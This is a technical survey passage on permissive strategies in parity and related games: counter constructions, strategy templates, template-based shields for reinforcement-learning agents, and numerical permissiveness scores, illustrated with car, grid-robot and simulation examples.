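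| State | Number | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | To R or X |
| X | 1 | To R |
| R | 2 | To L, or stay |

The smallest number that occurs infinitely often must be even, so the controller wins if it visits X only finitely often. It can return to X only by going from X to R, then to L, then back to X. A memoryless winning strategy must therefore forbid either the move from R to L or the move from L to X. It cannot forbid the move from X to R, because X has no other exit.

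Both strategies are maximal among memoryless strategies, since restoring the forbidden move restores the loop. Neither includes the other, because only the first lets the controller go back and forth between L and R forever, and only the second lets it start at L, pass through X and stay at R.

A permissive strategy has to allow both of these plays, so it must sometimes allow the move from L to X and sometimes the move from R to L. A memoryless strategy that allowed both moves would also allow the losing loop, so the controller has to remember whether it has already visited X. It could also allow up to five visits, or six, and each higher limit gives a more permissive strategy.

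### A counter for each odd number

The general construction turns any parity game into a safety game by adding one counter for each odd number p. If nₚ states have the number p, the counter for p runs from 0 to nₚ. All counters start at 0 and change when play leaves a state.

1. If the state has an even number, the counters for all larger odd numbers return to 0.
2. If the state has an odd number p, the counter for p goes up by 1, and the counters for all larger odd numbers return to 0.
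3. If the counter for p is already full, it returns to 0 and the counter for the next smaller odd number goes up instead. If that one is also full, the carry continues.
4. If the carry goes past the counter for 1, the counters overflow, and they stay in overflow forever.

The counters work like a car's odometer, with the counter for 1 as the leading digit. Suppose n₁ = 1 and n₃ = 2, and play keeps visiting states with the number 3. The counters start at (0, 0). The first five visits change them to (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the sixth causes an overflow. A visit to a state with the number 2 would reset the second digit, and a visit to a state with the number 0 would reset both.

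Each state of the new safety game consists of a state of the original parity game and the current counter values, and the only bad event is a counter overflow. This game has a most permissive strategy, which becomes a permissive strategy for the original parity game when the counters are used as memory.

In the three-state game, n₁ = 1, so there is one counter, with values 0 and 1. The number 2 never resets it, because the counter belongs to the smaller number 1. The counter reaches 1 when play first leaves X and overflows when play leaves X again. The deletion procedure therefore removes X with counter value 1. It keeps L with counter value 1, because the controller can still move to R. The procedure then stops.

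The resulting strategy allows every move until play has passed through X once, and from then on forbids only the move from L to X. It includes both memoryless strategies and also allows plays that neither of them allows, such as going from R to L, through X, and then back and forth between R and L forever.

The construction produces a deadline for the car that must come within one cell of the wall. States with d = 0 or 1 have the number 2, and all others have the number 1. After removing the losing states, 33 states with the number 1 remain, so n₁ = 33. No state has the number 0, so the counter never resets, and the car must arrive within 33 steps. From a standstill at d = 10, it can guarantee arrival in 6 steps, so it may wait for up to 27 steps first.

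This deadline is generous. A memoryless winning strategy can never let the car stand still for two steps in a row before it arrives, so the trip takes at most 18 steps from any state. The memoryless strategy that forbids only standing still at d = 2 or more is already permissive in this game. The counter strategy includes it and also allows waiting.

The resets also handle the road with a barrier, where a fixed deadline fails. If the barrier stays open once opened, the designer can give the number 0 to every state where it is closed. Each such state resets the counter, so the car's time starts to run only when the barrier opens.

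### Why the counters work

Two facts make the construction correct. Every play without an overflow wins, and no memoryless winning strategy ever causes an overflow.

For the first fact, suppose a play loses. The smallest number p that it visits infinitely often is then odd, and from some point on the play visits no number below p. Read the counters for 1 through p as a single value. A carry resets some of these counters but still increases the value. Otherwise, only states with numbers below p can reset them, and the play no longer visits those states. Each visit to p therefore raises the value by at least 1, so the counters overflow after at most (n₁ + 1)(n₃ + 1)…(nₚ + 1) visits. Hence a play without an overflow cannot lose.

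For the second fact, suppose that a memoryless strategy wins from the starting state but one of its plays leads to an overflow. An overflow requires a full counter, so there is a first time at which the play visits a state with some odd number p while the counter for p is already full. No carry has happened before then, so the counter reached nₚ through nₚ visits to states with the number p. The current visit brings the total to nₚ + 1, and the play has visited no smaller number between these visits, since that would have reset the counter.

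Only nₚ states have the number p, so play has visited one of them twice. The play between these two visits forms a loop whose smallest number is p. A memoryless strategy allows the same actions each time around the loop, and the environment can repeat its responses, so play can follow the loop forever. That play loses because p is odd, which contradicts the assumption that the strategy wins.

Every memoryless winning strategy thus avoids the only bad event in the safety game, and the most permissive strategy of that game includes it.

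Bernet and colleagues note that the approach extends to strategies with a memory of fixed size M. By the same argument, raising each limit from nₚ to M × nₚ is enough, because a repeated visit now has to match in both the state and the memory. In the three-state game, this allows M visits to X. No fixed amount of memory is enough for a permissive strategy in every game, but one set of counters is enough for all games of a given size.

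### One stored value per state

The safety game becomes very large when there are several odd numbers. If a game has 200 states and five odd numbers, each on 20 states, the counters have 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, possible combinations of values, so the safety game has about 817 million states. Storing a list of allowed actions for each state would be impractical.

Bernet and colleagues need only one reading per original state. They order readings by comparing the counter for 1 first, then, if those are equal, the counter for 3, and so on. Each update preserves this order, so if the controller can avoid an overflow from some state and reading, it can also avoid one from the same state with any lower reading. Each winning state s therefore has a highest reading M(s) from which the controller can still win.

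These values determine the whole strategy. The controller may move from s to t if its reading after leaving s is at most M(t). In the three-state game, M(L) = 1, M(R) = 1 and M(X) = 0. At L with reading 1, the controller may move to R because 1 ≤ M(R), but it may not move to X, because 1 > M(X). For the car standing at d = 10, the stored value is 27, which is the number of steps it may wait.

This shortcut depends on the carry. If the designer instead treated an attempt to raise a full counter as a bad event, the two proofs would still work, but the counters would have separate limits, and a state might have several maximal readings with no single highest one.

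To compute the values, a program starts with all counters full at every state and lowers any value that is too high. It uses the successor with the highest value at a controller state and the one with the lowest value at an environment state. The new value is the highest reading that, after the update, does not exceed the successor's value. If no reading qualifies, the state is losing. In the three-state game, the program only lowers M(X) from 1 to 0, because leaving X adds 1 and M(R) is 1. The procedure computes a greatest fixpoint, as deleting losing states does in a safety game, but it doesn't need to build the large game.

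### How hard are parity games?

For a game with n states and d different numbers, the procedure takes O(n^(d/2+1)) time and O(nd log n) space. In 2002 this matched the best known bounds for finding only the winning region. Bernet and colleagues point out that their procedure is the same as an algorithm Marcin Jurdziński published two years earlier for solving parity games, so his algorithm also computes a permissive strategy.

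The time bound is exponential in d. Later algorithms improved on it, but for 15 years none came close to polynomial time in the worst case. In 2017, Calude and colleagues published the first *quasipolynomial* algorithm in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*. The exponent of n in its time bound grows only about as fast as a logarithm. The algorithm adds a compact record of the play to the game. If the winner plays a memoryless strategy, the record correctly identifies the winner after a finite time. The counters of Bernet and colleagues serve much the same purpose, but they need up to about (d/2) log n bits, whereas the newer record needs only a fixed power of log n.

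Both records are what researchers now call *separating automata*. Such an automaton reads the numbers along a play, accepts every play that a memoryless winning strategy allows in games up to a given size, and rejects every losing play. Bernet and colleagues had already asked how small such an automaton could be, and noted that one of polynomial size would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games.

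That approach turned out not to work. The overview *Parity games, the quasipolynomial era* explains that separating automata are equivalent to *universal trees*, ordered trees large enough to contain every smaller tree of a certain kind. Czerwiński and colleagues first proved this equivalence and also showed that the automata and trees must be at least quasipolynomial in size.

A polynomial-time algorithm for parity games came from work on stochastic games in autumn 2026. In early October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games and two harder kinds of game: mean-payoff games, in which the controller maximises its long-run average reward, and stochastic games, in which chance decides some of the moves. In November, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, still called a polynomial-time algorithm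 for turn-based stochastic games a major open problem. On November 28, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reported such an algorithm for stochastic games in which both players see everything. Any parity game can be translated into one of these games in polynomial time, so the algorithm also solves parity games in polynomial time.

A designer can use such an algorithm to find the winning region and a single winning strategy, but a permissive strategy has to track far more behaviours. Small memory would have implied a fast algorithm, but the converse does not hold. The lower bound on separating automata still applies, so a memory structure that works for every game of a given size cannot be polynomial in size. The faster algorithm can still remove the losing states first, which lowers the counter limits. Strategy templates avoid counters by using local rules.

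### Muller games

In a *Muller game*, the designer lists sets of states, and the controller wins if the set of states visited infinitely often is one of them. Parity games are a special case, but in a general Muller game the controller may need memory to win. Permissiveness then needs a new definition, because there may be no memoryless winning strategies for a permissive strategy to include.

*Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2012) bases a permissive strategy on *scores*. The score of a set of states is the number of times that play has gone through the whole set since it last visited a state outside it. In a losing play, the score of some losing set grows without limit. Robert McNaughton, who introduced scores, proved that a winning controller can keep the score of every losing set at or below the factorial of the number of states. Later work lowered this bound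 to 2, whatever the size of the game.

The designer can therefore treat a score of 3 for any losing set as unsafe. This gives a safety game with the same winner from each original state. Its most permissive strategy yields a winning strategy for the Muller game that includes every strategy keeping the scores of all losing sets at 2 or below. Neider and colleagues call a winning strategy for a Muller game permissive if it has this property.

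Their example has a middle state, where the controller moves left or right, and two side states, where the environment either stays or returns to the middle. The controller loses if play keeps returning to the middle from only one side. It wins if play visits both sides infinitely often, or if the environment stays at one side forever. No memoryless strategy wins, because the controller has to remember which side it visited last.

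Suppose play starts in the middle and the controller goes left. The environment keeps play there for one step and then returns it to the middle. Play has gone through the set {left, middle} twice, once on the way out and once on the way back, so the score is 2. If the controller went left again, the environment could do the same and bring the score to 3. The strategy therefore lets the controller choose its first side freely and then makes it alternate. Going left twice before going right would also win, but this strategy does not allow it.

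The safety game for a Muller game with n states can have up to (n!)³ states, which is 216 for n = 3 and about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 10.

Neider and colleagues also describe the general pattern behind the scores and the counters. The designer needs a set of permitted finite histories that a finite automaton can recognise, with two properties:

- every infinite play whose beginnings are all permitted is winning;
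- from every winning state, the controller has a strategy that never leaves the permitted histories.

Leaving the permitted histories is then the bad event. In the car game, the histories that meet the 33-step deadline have both properties. With the barrier, the histories that meet a deadline counted from the start have only the first property, because the barrier may open too late. In both the parity and the Muller constructions, a play that leaves the permitted histories might still have been won. The safety game excludes those plays so that a shield has a rule it can check at every step.

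### What permissiveness costs the learner

The 3 × 3 grid experiment of Wen and colleagues quantifies the downside of a larger memory. If states where the controller's robot is in one of its two goal corners are numbered 0 and all others are numbered 1, the counter of Bernet and colleagues measures the time since the robot last visited a goal corner. Wen and colleagues used essentially this counter, but chose its limits themselves.

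| Counter limit | Highest learned value | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| No counter | 5.74 | 9.9 s |
| 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 s |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16.0 s |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27.3 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 41.5 s |
| 14 | 9.70 | 83.9 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 s |

With the first counter, which had a limit of 4, the robot earned 41% more reward than under the memoryless permissive strategy, and learning took about the same time. Raising the limit further brought smaller gains and made learning slower. Going from 4 to 6 added 0.77 to the value and about 6 seconds to the learning time, while going from 14 to 20 added 0.16 and 192 seconds.

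The learned values follow a simple formula. For a limit of k, they match

10 − 0.9ᵏ/(1 − 0.9ᵏ)

to all four decimal places that Wen and colleagues report. This is the return of a robot that earns a reward of 1 on every move except one in every k. A trip to a corner therefore seems to cost the robot exactly one reward in the worst case, and a higher limit lets it make the trip less often. The value for the memoryless strategy fits the formula with k = 2, as if the robot missed every second reward.

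Counting states as Bernet and colleagues do would give a limit of about 56, since the controller's robot can be in 7 cells other than the two corners and the other robot in any of the remaining 8. If the formula continued to hold, the reward would be 9.997. This limit would guarantee that the strategy includes every memoryless winning strategy, but it would add less than 0.14 to the reward obtained with a limit of 20, and learning would probably take much longer. For this reward, a designer could reasonably stop at a limit of 10 or 14.

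On the 4 × 4 grid, where the learned values fell short of the best possible, Wen and colleagues used no such series of limits. A time limit would fit poorly there because the controller's robot doesn't have to visit its corners while the other robot stays away from its own. The designer could instead use a counter based on the parity construction, assigning 0 when the controller's robot completes a round of its corners, 1 when the other robot completes a round, and 2 at all other times. The counter would then measure how many rounds the other robot has completed since the controller's robot last completed one. A higher limit would let the controller's robot collect rewards for longer before its next trip, and might recover much of the lost value, as it did on the smaller grid.

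## Can local rules describe many winning strategies at once?

Counters turn a liveness objective into a safety game by limiting how long the controller may delay, but every limit excludes some winning plays. In 2023, Anand and colleagues proposed a description without such limits, the *strategy template*. A template is a set of rules about what the controller may do in particular states, and it represents all strategies that obey them. There are three kinds of rules.

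- The controller never takes an *unsafe* action.
- It takes a *co-live* action only finitely often.
- A *live group* is a set of actions. If play keeps returning to states where these actions are available, the controller must keep taking actions from the group.

Each rule applies to an action in a particular state, so accelerating can be unsafe at d = 7, v = 2 and safe in other states. A template is winning if every strategy that satisfies it wins.

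A safety objective needs only the first kind of rule. Forbidding every action that could take play out of the winning region gives exactly the most permissive strategy.

### A template for the car

Suppose again that the car must eventually come within one cell of the wall. It has no reverse gear, so once it arrives it stays there, and the goal is equivalent to visiting the wall zone infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective. The algorithm removes the unsafe actions and then works outward from the good states.

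1. It adds every state from which play must reach a good state, whatever the players do.
2. It finds the controller's states that have an action leading straight into this set. These actions form one live group.
3. It adds those states to the set and repeats the steps until the set covers the winning region.

A play that keeps visiting an outer layer must keep taking actions that lead inward, so it reaches the good states again and again.

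In the car game, the first live group consists of accelerating at d = 2, v = 0 and keeping the speed at d = 2, v = 1. Later groups cover states further from the wall. The car can return to a state only by standing still, so together the groups require only that the car not stand forever at d = 2 or more.

This template includes every winning strategy, although the game has no most permissive strategy. This is possible because a template is not itself a strategy. After a thousand steps at d = 10, the rules still allow both waiting and accelerating, and an agent free to take either action at every step might wait forever, so someone still has to choose a particular strategy from the template.

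A co-Büchi objective requires the controller to visit bad states only finitely often. The algorithm starts from the region where the controller can avoid bad states forever and marks as co-live the actions that leave this region. It then works outward, also marking actions that bring play no closer to the region. If every state outside the wall zone is bad, standing still at d = 2 or more becomes co-live. For the car, this template describes the same strategies as the live groups. Both algorithms take O(nm) time for n states and m edges.

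A program can extract a winning strategy in O(m) time by deleting the unsafe and co-live actions and cycling through the remaining actions in each state. *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) points out that this strategy never uses a co-live action, although the template allows a finite number of uses. The paper's alternative strategy chooses actions at random and makes a co-live action less likely each time the controller takes it.

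### Parity objectives

For parity games, Anand and colleagues extend a recursive algorithm by Zielonka. It begins with the smallest number x in the game.

- If x is even, the algorithm sets aside the states from which the controller can force a visit to x, and solves the rest. If the controller wins everywhere in the rest, the algorithm keeps the rules it found there and adds live groups that lead to x from the states it set aside. Otherwise, it removes the states from which the environment wins and starts again.
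- If x is odd, the algorithm sets aside the states from which the environment can force a visit to x, and solves the rest. If the controller wins some region there, actions that leave this region become co-live, and new live groups lead into it. The algorithm then removes the states from which the controller can reach the region and solves what remains.

Computing a template takes n^(d+O(1)) time, where d is the largest priority in the game. Zielonka's algorithm has the same bound, so in the worst case finding a template takes about as long as finding a single strategy with that algorithm.

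### Winning strategies that a template leaves out

Some templates are less complete than the car's. In an example by Anand and colleagues, the controller must keep visiting state D. From state A it can move directly to D, or to B, where the environment moves either to D or back to A. The template puts the direct move from A to D in a live group. A controller that tries B first and moves directly to D only if the environment sends it back to A also wins. But if the environment always moves from B to D, this controller never uses the direct move and so breaks the rule.

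That strategy needs memory, but a small change to the game produces a memoryless one. Suppose the environment's other move from B leads to a new state C, where the controller can wait or move to D. The controller can win by always moving from A to B and from C to D. The algorithm puts the moves from A to D and from C to D in one live group. Under this strategy, the controller never uses either move if the environment always moves from B to D.

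A template can therefore leave out strategies that a permissive strategy in the sense of Bernet and colleagues must include. However, the car's template includes waits of any finite length, and no setting of the counters does. According to Anand and colleagues, an earlier kind of template captures all winning strategies, but it takes more computation and loses many solutions when a designer combines several goals.

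### Several goals and broken actuators

To combine goals, the designer computes a template for each one and applies all the rules together. Any strategy that obeys all the rules meets every goal, but the rules may conflict. A conflict occurs if every action in a state is unsafe or co-live, or if some live group includes actions from a state and all of those actions are unsafe or co-live. The templates that the algorithms produce for a single goal have no conflicts.

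When a conflict occurs, the program requires play to eventually stop visiting the affected states by giving them an odd number smaller than all the others, and then computes the templates again. The result is correct, but it may miss solutions. In one example, the controller must visit state b only finitely often, and must also either visit b infinitely often or stay at state a forever from some point on. Staying at a meets both goals. But the template for the second goal requires the controller to keep moving towards b, which the first template forbids in the long run. The program therefore finds no winning states, although the controller can win from all of them.

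Anand and colleagues tested their program, PeSTel, against GenZiel, an exact solver for games with several parity goals. They adapted the games from a yearly competition for synthesis programs.

| Test | Mean time, PeSTel | Mean time, GenZiel | Games in which PeSTel was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 games, all goals at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
| About 1,400 games, all goals at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
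| The same 1,400 games, goals added one by one | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

PeSTel was faster than GenZiel in most games, though a few hard games sometimes made its mean time longer. The controller could not win these hard games from any state. GenZiel detected this early, but PeSTel detected it only after solving most of the goals separately. When goals arrived one by one, PeSTel could reuse its earlier templates, while GenZiel had to start again each time. PeSTel found the whole winning region in every game it finished, so conflicts like the one above may be rare in practice. However, the goals in the larger set were partly random, and a designer's real goals may conflict more often.

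Templates also help when an actuator breaks. The program marks the unavailable actions as unsafe and checks for conflicts, which takes linear time. If there are none, the old template still works. The researchers disabled randomly chosen actions in over 200 parity games. Most games had no conflict even with 30% of the actions disabled, and the conflicts in the other games affected very few states.

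### A shield that pushes

A shield for a liveness objective sometimes has to push the agent towards the goal as well as block actions. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) build such a shield from a template. The shield works on a trained agent that picks each action a in the current state with probability μ(a), and it changes these probabilities before the agent draws an action.

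The shield keeps two kinds of count. For a co-live action, c(a) is the number of times the agent has taken it in this state. For a live group H, c(H) is the number of times the agent has passed through one of the group's states without taking an action from the group, since it last took one. The shield first computes

- μ″(a) = 0, if a is unsafe;
- μ″(a) = μ(a) − γ·c(a), if a is co-live;
- μ″(a) = μ(a) + γ·c(H), if a belongs to the live group H;
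- μ″(a) = μ(a), otherwise.

It then replaces negative values with 0 and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Finally, it removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold θ and rescales again. The *enforcement parameter* γ sets how strongly the shield intervenes, and an operator can change it while the agent runs.

Suppose the car is at d = 10, and its agent waits with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1. Let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After four steps of waiting, the live-group rule raises the value for accelerating to 0.1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so the agent now accelerates with probability 0.5/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 36%. The shield reduces the probability that the car is still at d = 10 after ten steps from 35% to 1%.

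After 170 steps of waiting, the probability of waiting another step falls to the threshold, so the shield blocks waiting and the car must accelerate. A smaller γ postpones this deadline. If the designer instead marks standing still as co-live, the same γ and θ allow at most nine steps of waiting, although both templates describe the same set of strategies.

If the template models the environment as an opponent, every play of the shielded agent from the winning region meets the objective. If it models the environment as random, the agent meets the objective with probability 1. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) instead preserves liveness goals by repairing the specification.

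### What minimal interference can mean here

A shield that followed the minimal-interference rule for safety shields would never push the car towards the wall, because the car could always wait one more step and still reach the goal. Anand and colleagues therefore measure how much the shield changes the agent's behaviour.

Their first result concerns histories of a fixed length that can still be extended to a winning play. For any ε > 0, there are settings of γ and θ at which each of these histories is at most ε less likely with the shield than without it. As stated, this is too strong if the template contains unsafe actions, and the result has to exclude histories that contain them. For example, a car that accelerates at d = 7, v = 2 and never slips can still stop safely near the wall, but the shield gives accelerating there probability 0 at every setting.

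The second result is that the designer can choose settings that make the average change to the agent's probabilities over an infinite play as small as desired, provided the template contains only live groups. A template with unsafe or co-live actions may force the agent to give up an action it would otherwise keep taking forever.

Neither result identifies a shield that interferes least. For any γ > 0, the designer can choose a smaller γ that interferes less with the waiting car, just as a winning strategy for the car can always be relaxed to allow one more step of waiting. But at γ = 0 the shield no longer pushes the car, and an agent that always waits never arrives.

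The same settings can keep the agent's discounted return within ε of its return without the shield, if the controller can win from every state. Average reward over an infinite play needs a further condition. For Büchi objectives, *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can alternate between collecting rewards and visiting the goal. The car fails this condition because it can never return to d = 10 once it leaves. If it earns 1 for each step there, a small γ lets it collect most of the discounted return before it leaves, but its long-run average reward still falls to 0.

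### Tests in simulation

FactoryBot is a simulated robot on a grid. Anand and colleagues generated 383 grids, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells, and trained the robot only to maximize average reward. They then added a shield that made the robot keep returning to a target region, and ran the robot for 100,000 steps on each grid. As they raised γ, the robot visited the region more often and received less reward. Both effects were stronger when the region was far from the rewards.

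In these grids, a robot that gives every action some positive probability meets the formal objective with probability 1 even without a shield. It visits the region infinitely often, but very rarely. Adding more randomness to its policy barely helped, because the robot then wandered over the whole grid. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often.

The second test used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook together, to see how large a game the method could handle. The shield had to make the agents keep producing soups that followed an extra recipe. The games had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing a shield took up to about an hour, but the designer has to do this only once.

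The researchers used LunarLander to test the method without an accurate model. They trained an agent to land a spacecraft safely anywhere, then gave it the task of landing on a randomly placed pad. The spacecraft's true state has eight continuous dimensions, but the shield used only a 60 × 60 grid of positions and assumed that each action moved the craft by one cell. They compared three versions over 200 random starts.

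| Version | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| Template shield | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield was meant to stop the craft from leaving the area or landing off the pad, but did not steer it towards the pad. The template shield's result depends on a good choice of γ. It also has no formal guarantee, because the grid doesn't describe how the craft really moves. This matters in practice, since 13% of runs missed the pad, but even a crude model made the shield useful.

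### Chance, simultaneous moves and batteries

Phalakarn and colleagues extended templates to stochastic games, where chance decides some moves and the controller must win with probability 1. Their algorithm replaces each chance state with a small group of ordinary states, computes a template for the resulting parity game, and deletes the rules for the added states.

When both players move at the same time, the controller may have to randomise. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must reach a green cell alone while a second robot moves simultaneously. If the first robot's direction were predictable, the second could always thwart it, so a live rule requires the first robot to give both directions a positive probability. A co-live rule requires the sum of an action's probabilities over the whole play to be finite,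 so that the robot eventually stops taking the action. Lowering the probability at each step may not be enough, because if it is 1/n at step n, the sum grows without limit.

Other goals involve quantities such as battery charge. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) labels each action with the smallest charge at which the controller can take it and still never run out. If an action uses 3 units and leads to a state that requires 4, the controller may take it with a charge of 7 or more. Never running out is a safety requirement once the charge is part of the state, and the template formed by these labels includes every winning strategy. For the related goal of keeping the long-run average of gains and losses at zero or above, the template includes every winning strategy with finite memory.

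Two such templates are harder to combine than the earlier ones, because meeting two long-run averages at once may require infinite memory. A battery template combines with unsafe and co-live rules as long as those rules leave every state at least one of its actions with the lowest required charge.

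## Can permissiveness be measured with a number?

Comparing strategies by the behaviours they allow leaves many pairs unranked. In the car game, Hopping lets the car set off from a standstill and Rolling lets it hold speed 1, but neither allows everything the other does. This matters little in a safety game, because a single strategy allows the behaviours of all the others. Where no such strategy exists, the designer still has to choose one, and a numerical score would make any two strategies comparable.

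Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games*, proposed scoring a strategy by the actions it blocks. The designer gives each action a weight. At each step of a play, the strategy incurs a penalty equal to the total weight of the actions it blocks there. A lower penalty means a more permissive strategy.

### Three ways to add up penalties

Let cₜ be the penalty at step t. There are three versions of the score for a play:

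- the total, c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …;
- the discounted total, c₀ + λc₁ + λ²c₂ + …, where λ is between 0 and 1, so that early blocking counts for more;
- the long-run average, which is the limit of (c₀ + … + cₙ₋₁)/n as n grows.

The score of a strategy is that of its worst play, the one with the highest penalty.

If every action in the car game has weight 1, the total is infinite and the average is 1 for every winning strategy. The road is short and each move uses up at least one cell, so even a car that moves whenever it is allowed to must eventually stop for good. From then on, the strategy blocks accelerating at every step. The average is therefore the same for the most permissive strategy and for Parked, which never lets the car set off. The discounted score does distinguish them, and the table gives its values for λ = 0.9.

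| Strategy | Starting at d = 10, v = 0 | Starting at d = 10, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 10 | 11 |
| Hopping | 9.66 | 10.69 |
| Rolling | 10 | 10.59 |
| Most permissive | 9.49 | 10.47 |

Hopping and Rolling now have a ranking, but it depends on where the car starts.

Bouyer and colleagues developed the scores for games in which the controller must reach a goal. Play ends at the goal, so the total penalty is finite. In one of their examples, the controller can move from state a to b, c or d. It can win from b with a penalty of 6 and from d with a penalty of 2, while c leads back to a. Blocking the moves to b and c adds penalties of 5 and 1, and winning from d adds 2, for a total of 8. Blocking only the move to c adds 1, and winning from b or d adds at most 6, for a total of at most 7. The second strategy is better, even though it allows the move to b, where the remaining penalty is higher.

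For the total penalty, an optimal memoryless strategy always exists, and a program can find it in polynomial time. Apart from the penalties for blocking actions in the current state, the score depends only on the worst allowed successor. A strategy that allows one successor can therefore also allow every successor with a lower remaining penalty, which avoids the penalty for blocking them and adds nothing. The program sorts the successors by remaining penalty and tries the set containing the best one, then the best two, and so on. In a state with 10 actions, it tries only 10 of the 1,023 non-empty sets.

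With discounting, there may be no optimal strategy. Suppose the controller can wait or move to the goal, and blocking either action adds a penalty of 1. If it allows both for k steps and then blocks waiting, the discounted penalty is λᵏ. As with the waiting car, a larger k is always better, but the waiting must eventually end. Here, though, the designer can see from the score when further delay hardly matters. At λ = 0.9, allowing both actions for 44 steps brings the penalty below 0.01.

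In general, the controller can get as close as desired to the best discounted score by following one memoryless strategy for long enough and then switching to another that reaches the goal. In a game that only requires safety, a single memoryless strategy is optimal.

The problem of deciding whether some strategy has a discounted penalty below a given bound is in both NP and coNP, so every "yes" or "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. This does not by itself give a fast way to find the answer.

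### Average penalties in parity games

*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) extended the long-run average to parity objectives. Every losing play gets an infinite penalty, so a strategy has a finite score only if it wins.

To compute the best score, they translate the game into a *mean-payoff parity game*, where the controller chooses a single move at each turn and tries to maximise its long-run average reward while also meeting the parity objective. Each choice of a set in the original game becomes two moves in the new one. The controller names a set of actions, then the opponent picks one action from it. Naming the set earns a reward of −2 times the weight of the actions left out. The factor of 2 makes up for the extra move, so the best average reward is exactly the negative of the lowest average penalty.

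This first translation needs a separate state for every set of actions, so its size can be exponential. A second translation has polynomial size because it goes through the actions one at a time. The controller allows or blocks each action, and whenever it allows one, the opponent may adopt it as its current choice. After the last action, play follows the opponent's latest choice. This gives the same result because the opponent has an optimal strategy that ranks each state's successors in a fixed order and picks the allowed one that is worst for the controller. It can find that successor by comparing each new option with its current choice.

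Deciding whether a given average penalty is achievable is therefore also in NP and coNP. The short proof of a "no" answer is an optimal strategy for the opponent, which needs no memory. A "yes" answer is harder to prove because the controller may need infinite memory. Suppose the controller must leave a state infinitely often, and blocking the loop that stays there carries a penalty of 2. If it blocks the loop once every k steps, the average penalty is about 2/k, which falls to 0 if the controller keeps increasing k during play. The proof of a "yes" answer therefore consists of memoryless strategies for parts of the game, which the controller can combine into a full strategy.

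Every parity game that the controller can win thus has a strategy with the best average penalty, even if it has no most permissive strategy. But the best strategy is rarely unique. A controller that lets k grow twice as fast also has an average of 0, and so does one that starts by waiting a million steps. Anything that happens only finitely often has no effect on the average, which is why an optimum exists and also why so many different strategies reach it.

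With n states, m edges, d different numbers and a largest weight of W, the algorithm takes O(nᵈ⁺³mW) time. This is exponential in d.

### Permissiveness and cost together

A controller may need to reach its goal using little time or energy. Allowing more options usually makes a strategy's worst case worse, because some of the options are slower. In *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, Brihaye and Goeminne (2023) handle such trade-offs by putting several weights on each edge, such as time and energy, and adding up each kind separately until play reaches the goal. For permissiveness, one sum can record the penalty for blocked actions and another the time or energy used to reach the goal.

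Suppose one strategy has a penalty of 3 and takes at most 20 minutes, and another has a penalty of 5 and takes at most 12. If the designer ranks penalty first and uses time only to break ties, the first strategy is better. This ranking always gives a single best pair of values, which a program can find in polynomial time. If the designer doesn't want to rank the two quantities, neither strategy beats the other, which is the problem a single score was meant to remove. The program then has to compute the *Pareto frontier*, the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair improves on. This takes exponential time, and the controller may need memory to track the penalty and time accumulated so far. Deciding whether the controller can stay within given limits on all the sums at once is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

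In *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*, Goeminne and Monmege apply the 2009 penalties to games with several players. They look for permissive strategies, one for each player, such that any choice among the allowed actions gives an equilibrium.

### When blocking more gives a better score

Even in a safety game, the most permissive strategy does not always have the best score. Bouyer and colleagues noted in 2009 that blocking an action early may avoid a large penalty later. A small invented game shows how much the best-scoring strategy can differ from the most permissive one.

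A robot starts at a fork, where it can enter a hall or step onto a ledge. It can never return to the fork. In the hall, it can go straight or turn at every step, and both are safe. On the ledge, it has the same two actions, but turning makes it fall. Every action has weight 1.

The most permissive strategy allows both actions at the fork and both in the hall, and blocks only turning on the ledge. A stricter strategy, Hall Only, also blocks the step onto the ledge.

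| Score | Most permissive | Hall Only |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Infinite | 1 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0 |

Hall Only blocks one action once. In the worst play under the most permissive strategy, the robot takes the ledge, where the strategy must block turning at every step. Hall Only scores better in all three versions, although the most permissive strategy allows every behaviour that Hall Only allows and many more.

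Allowing the step onto the ledge removes one penalty at the fork, but it also adds new plays, and the score depends on the worst play. Raising the weight of that step helps only in the discounted version. If the penalty for blocking it is 20, Hall Only scores 20, against 9 for the strategy that allows it. The average for Hall Only remains 0 however large the weight is, because the penalty occurs only once.

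Which comparison is more useful depends on what the designer wants the freedom for. If a learning agent earns its reward on the ledge, Hall Only removes the best safe policy. The most permissive shield always keeps that policy, but a shield with a good penalty score may not.

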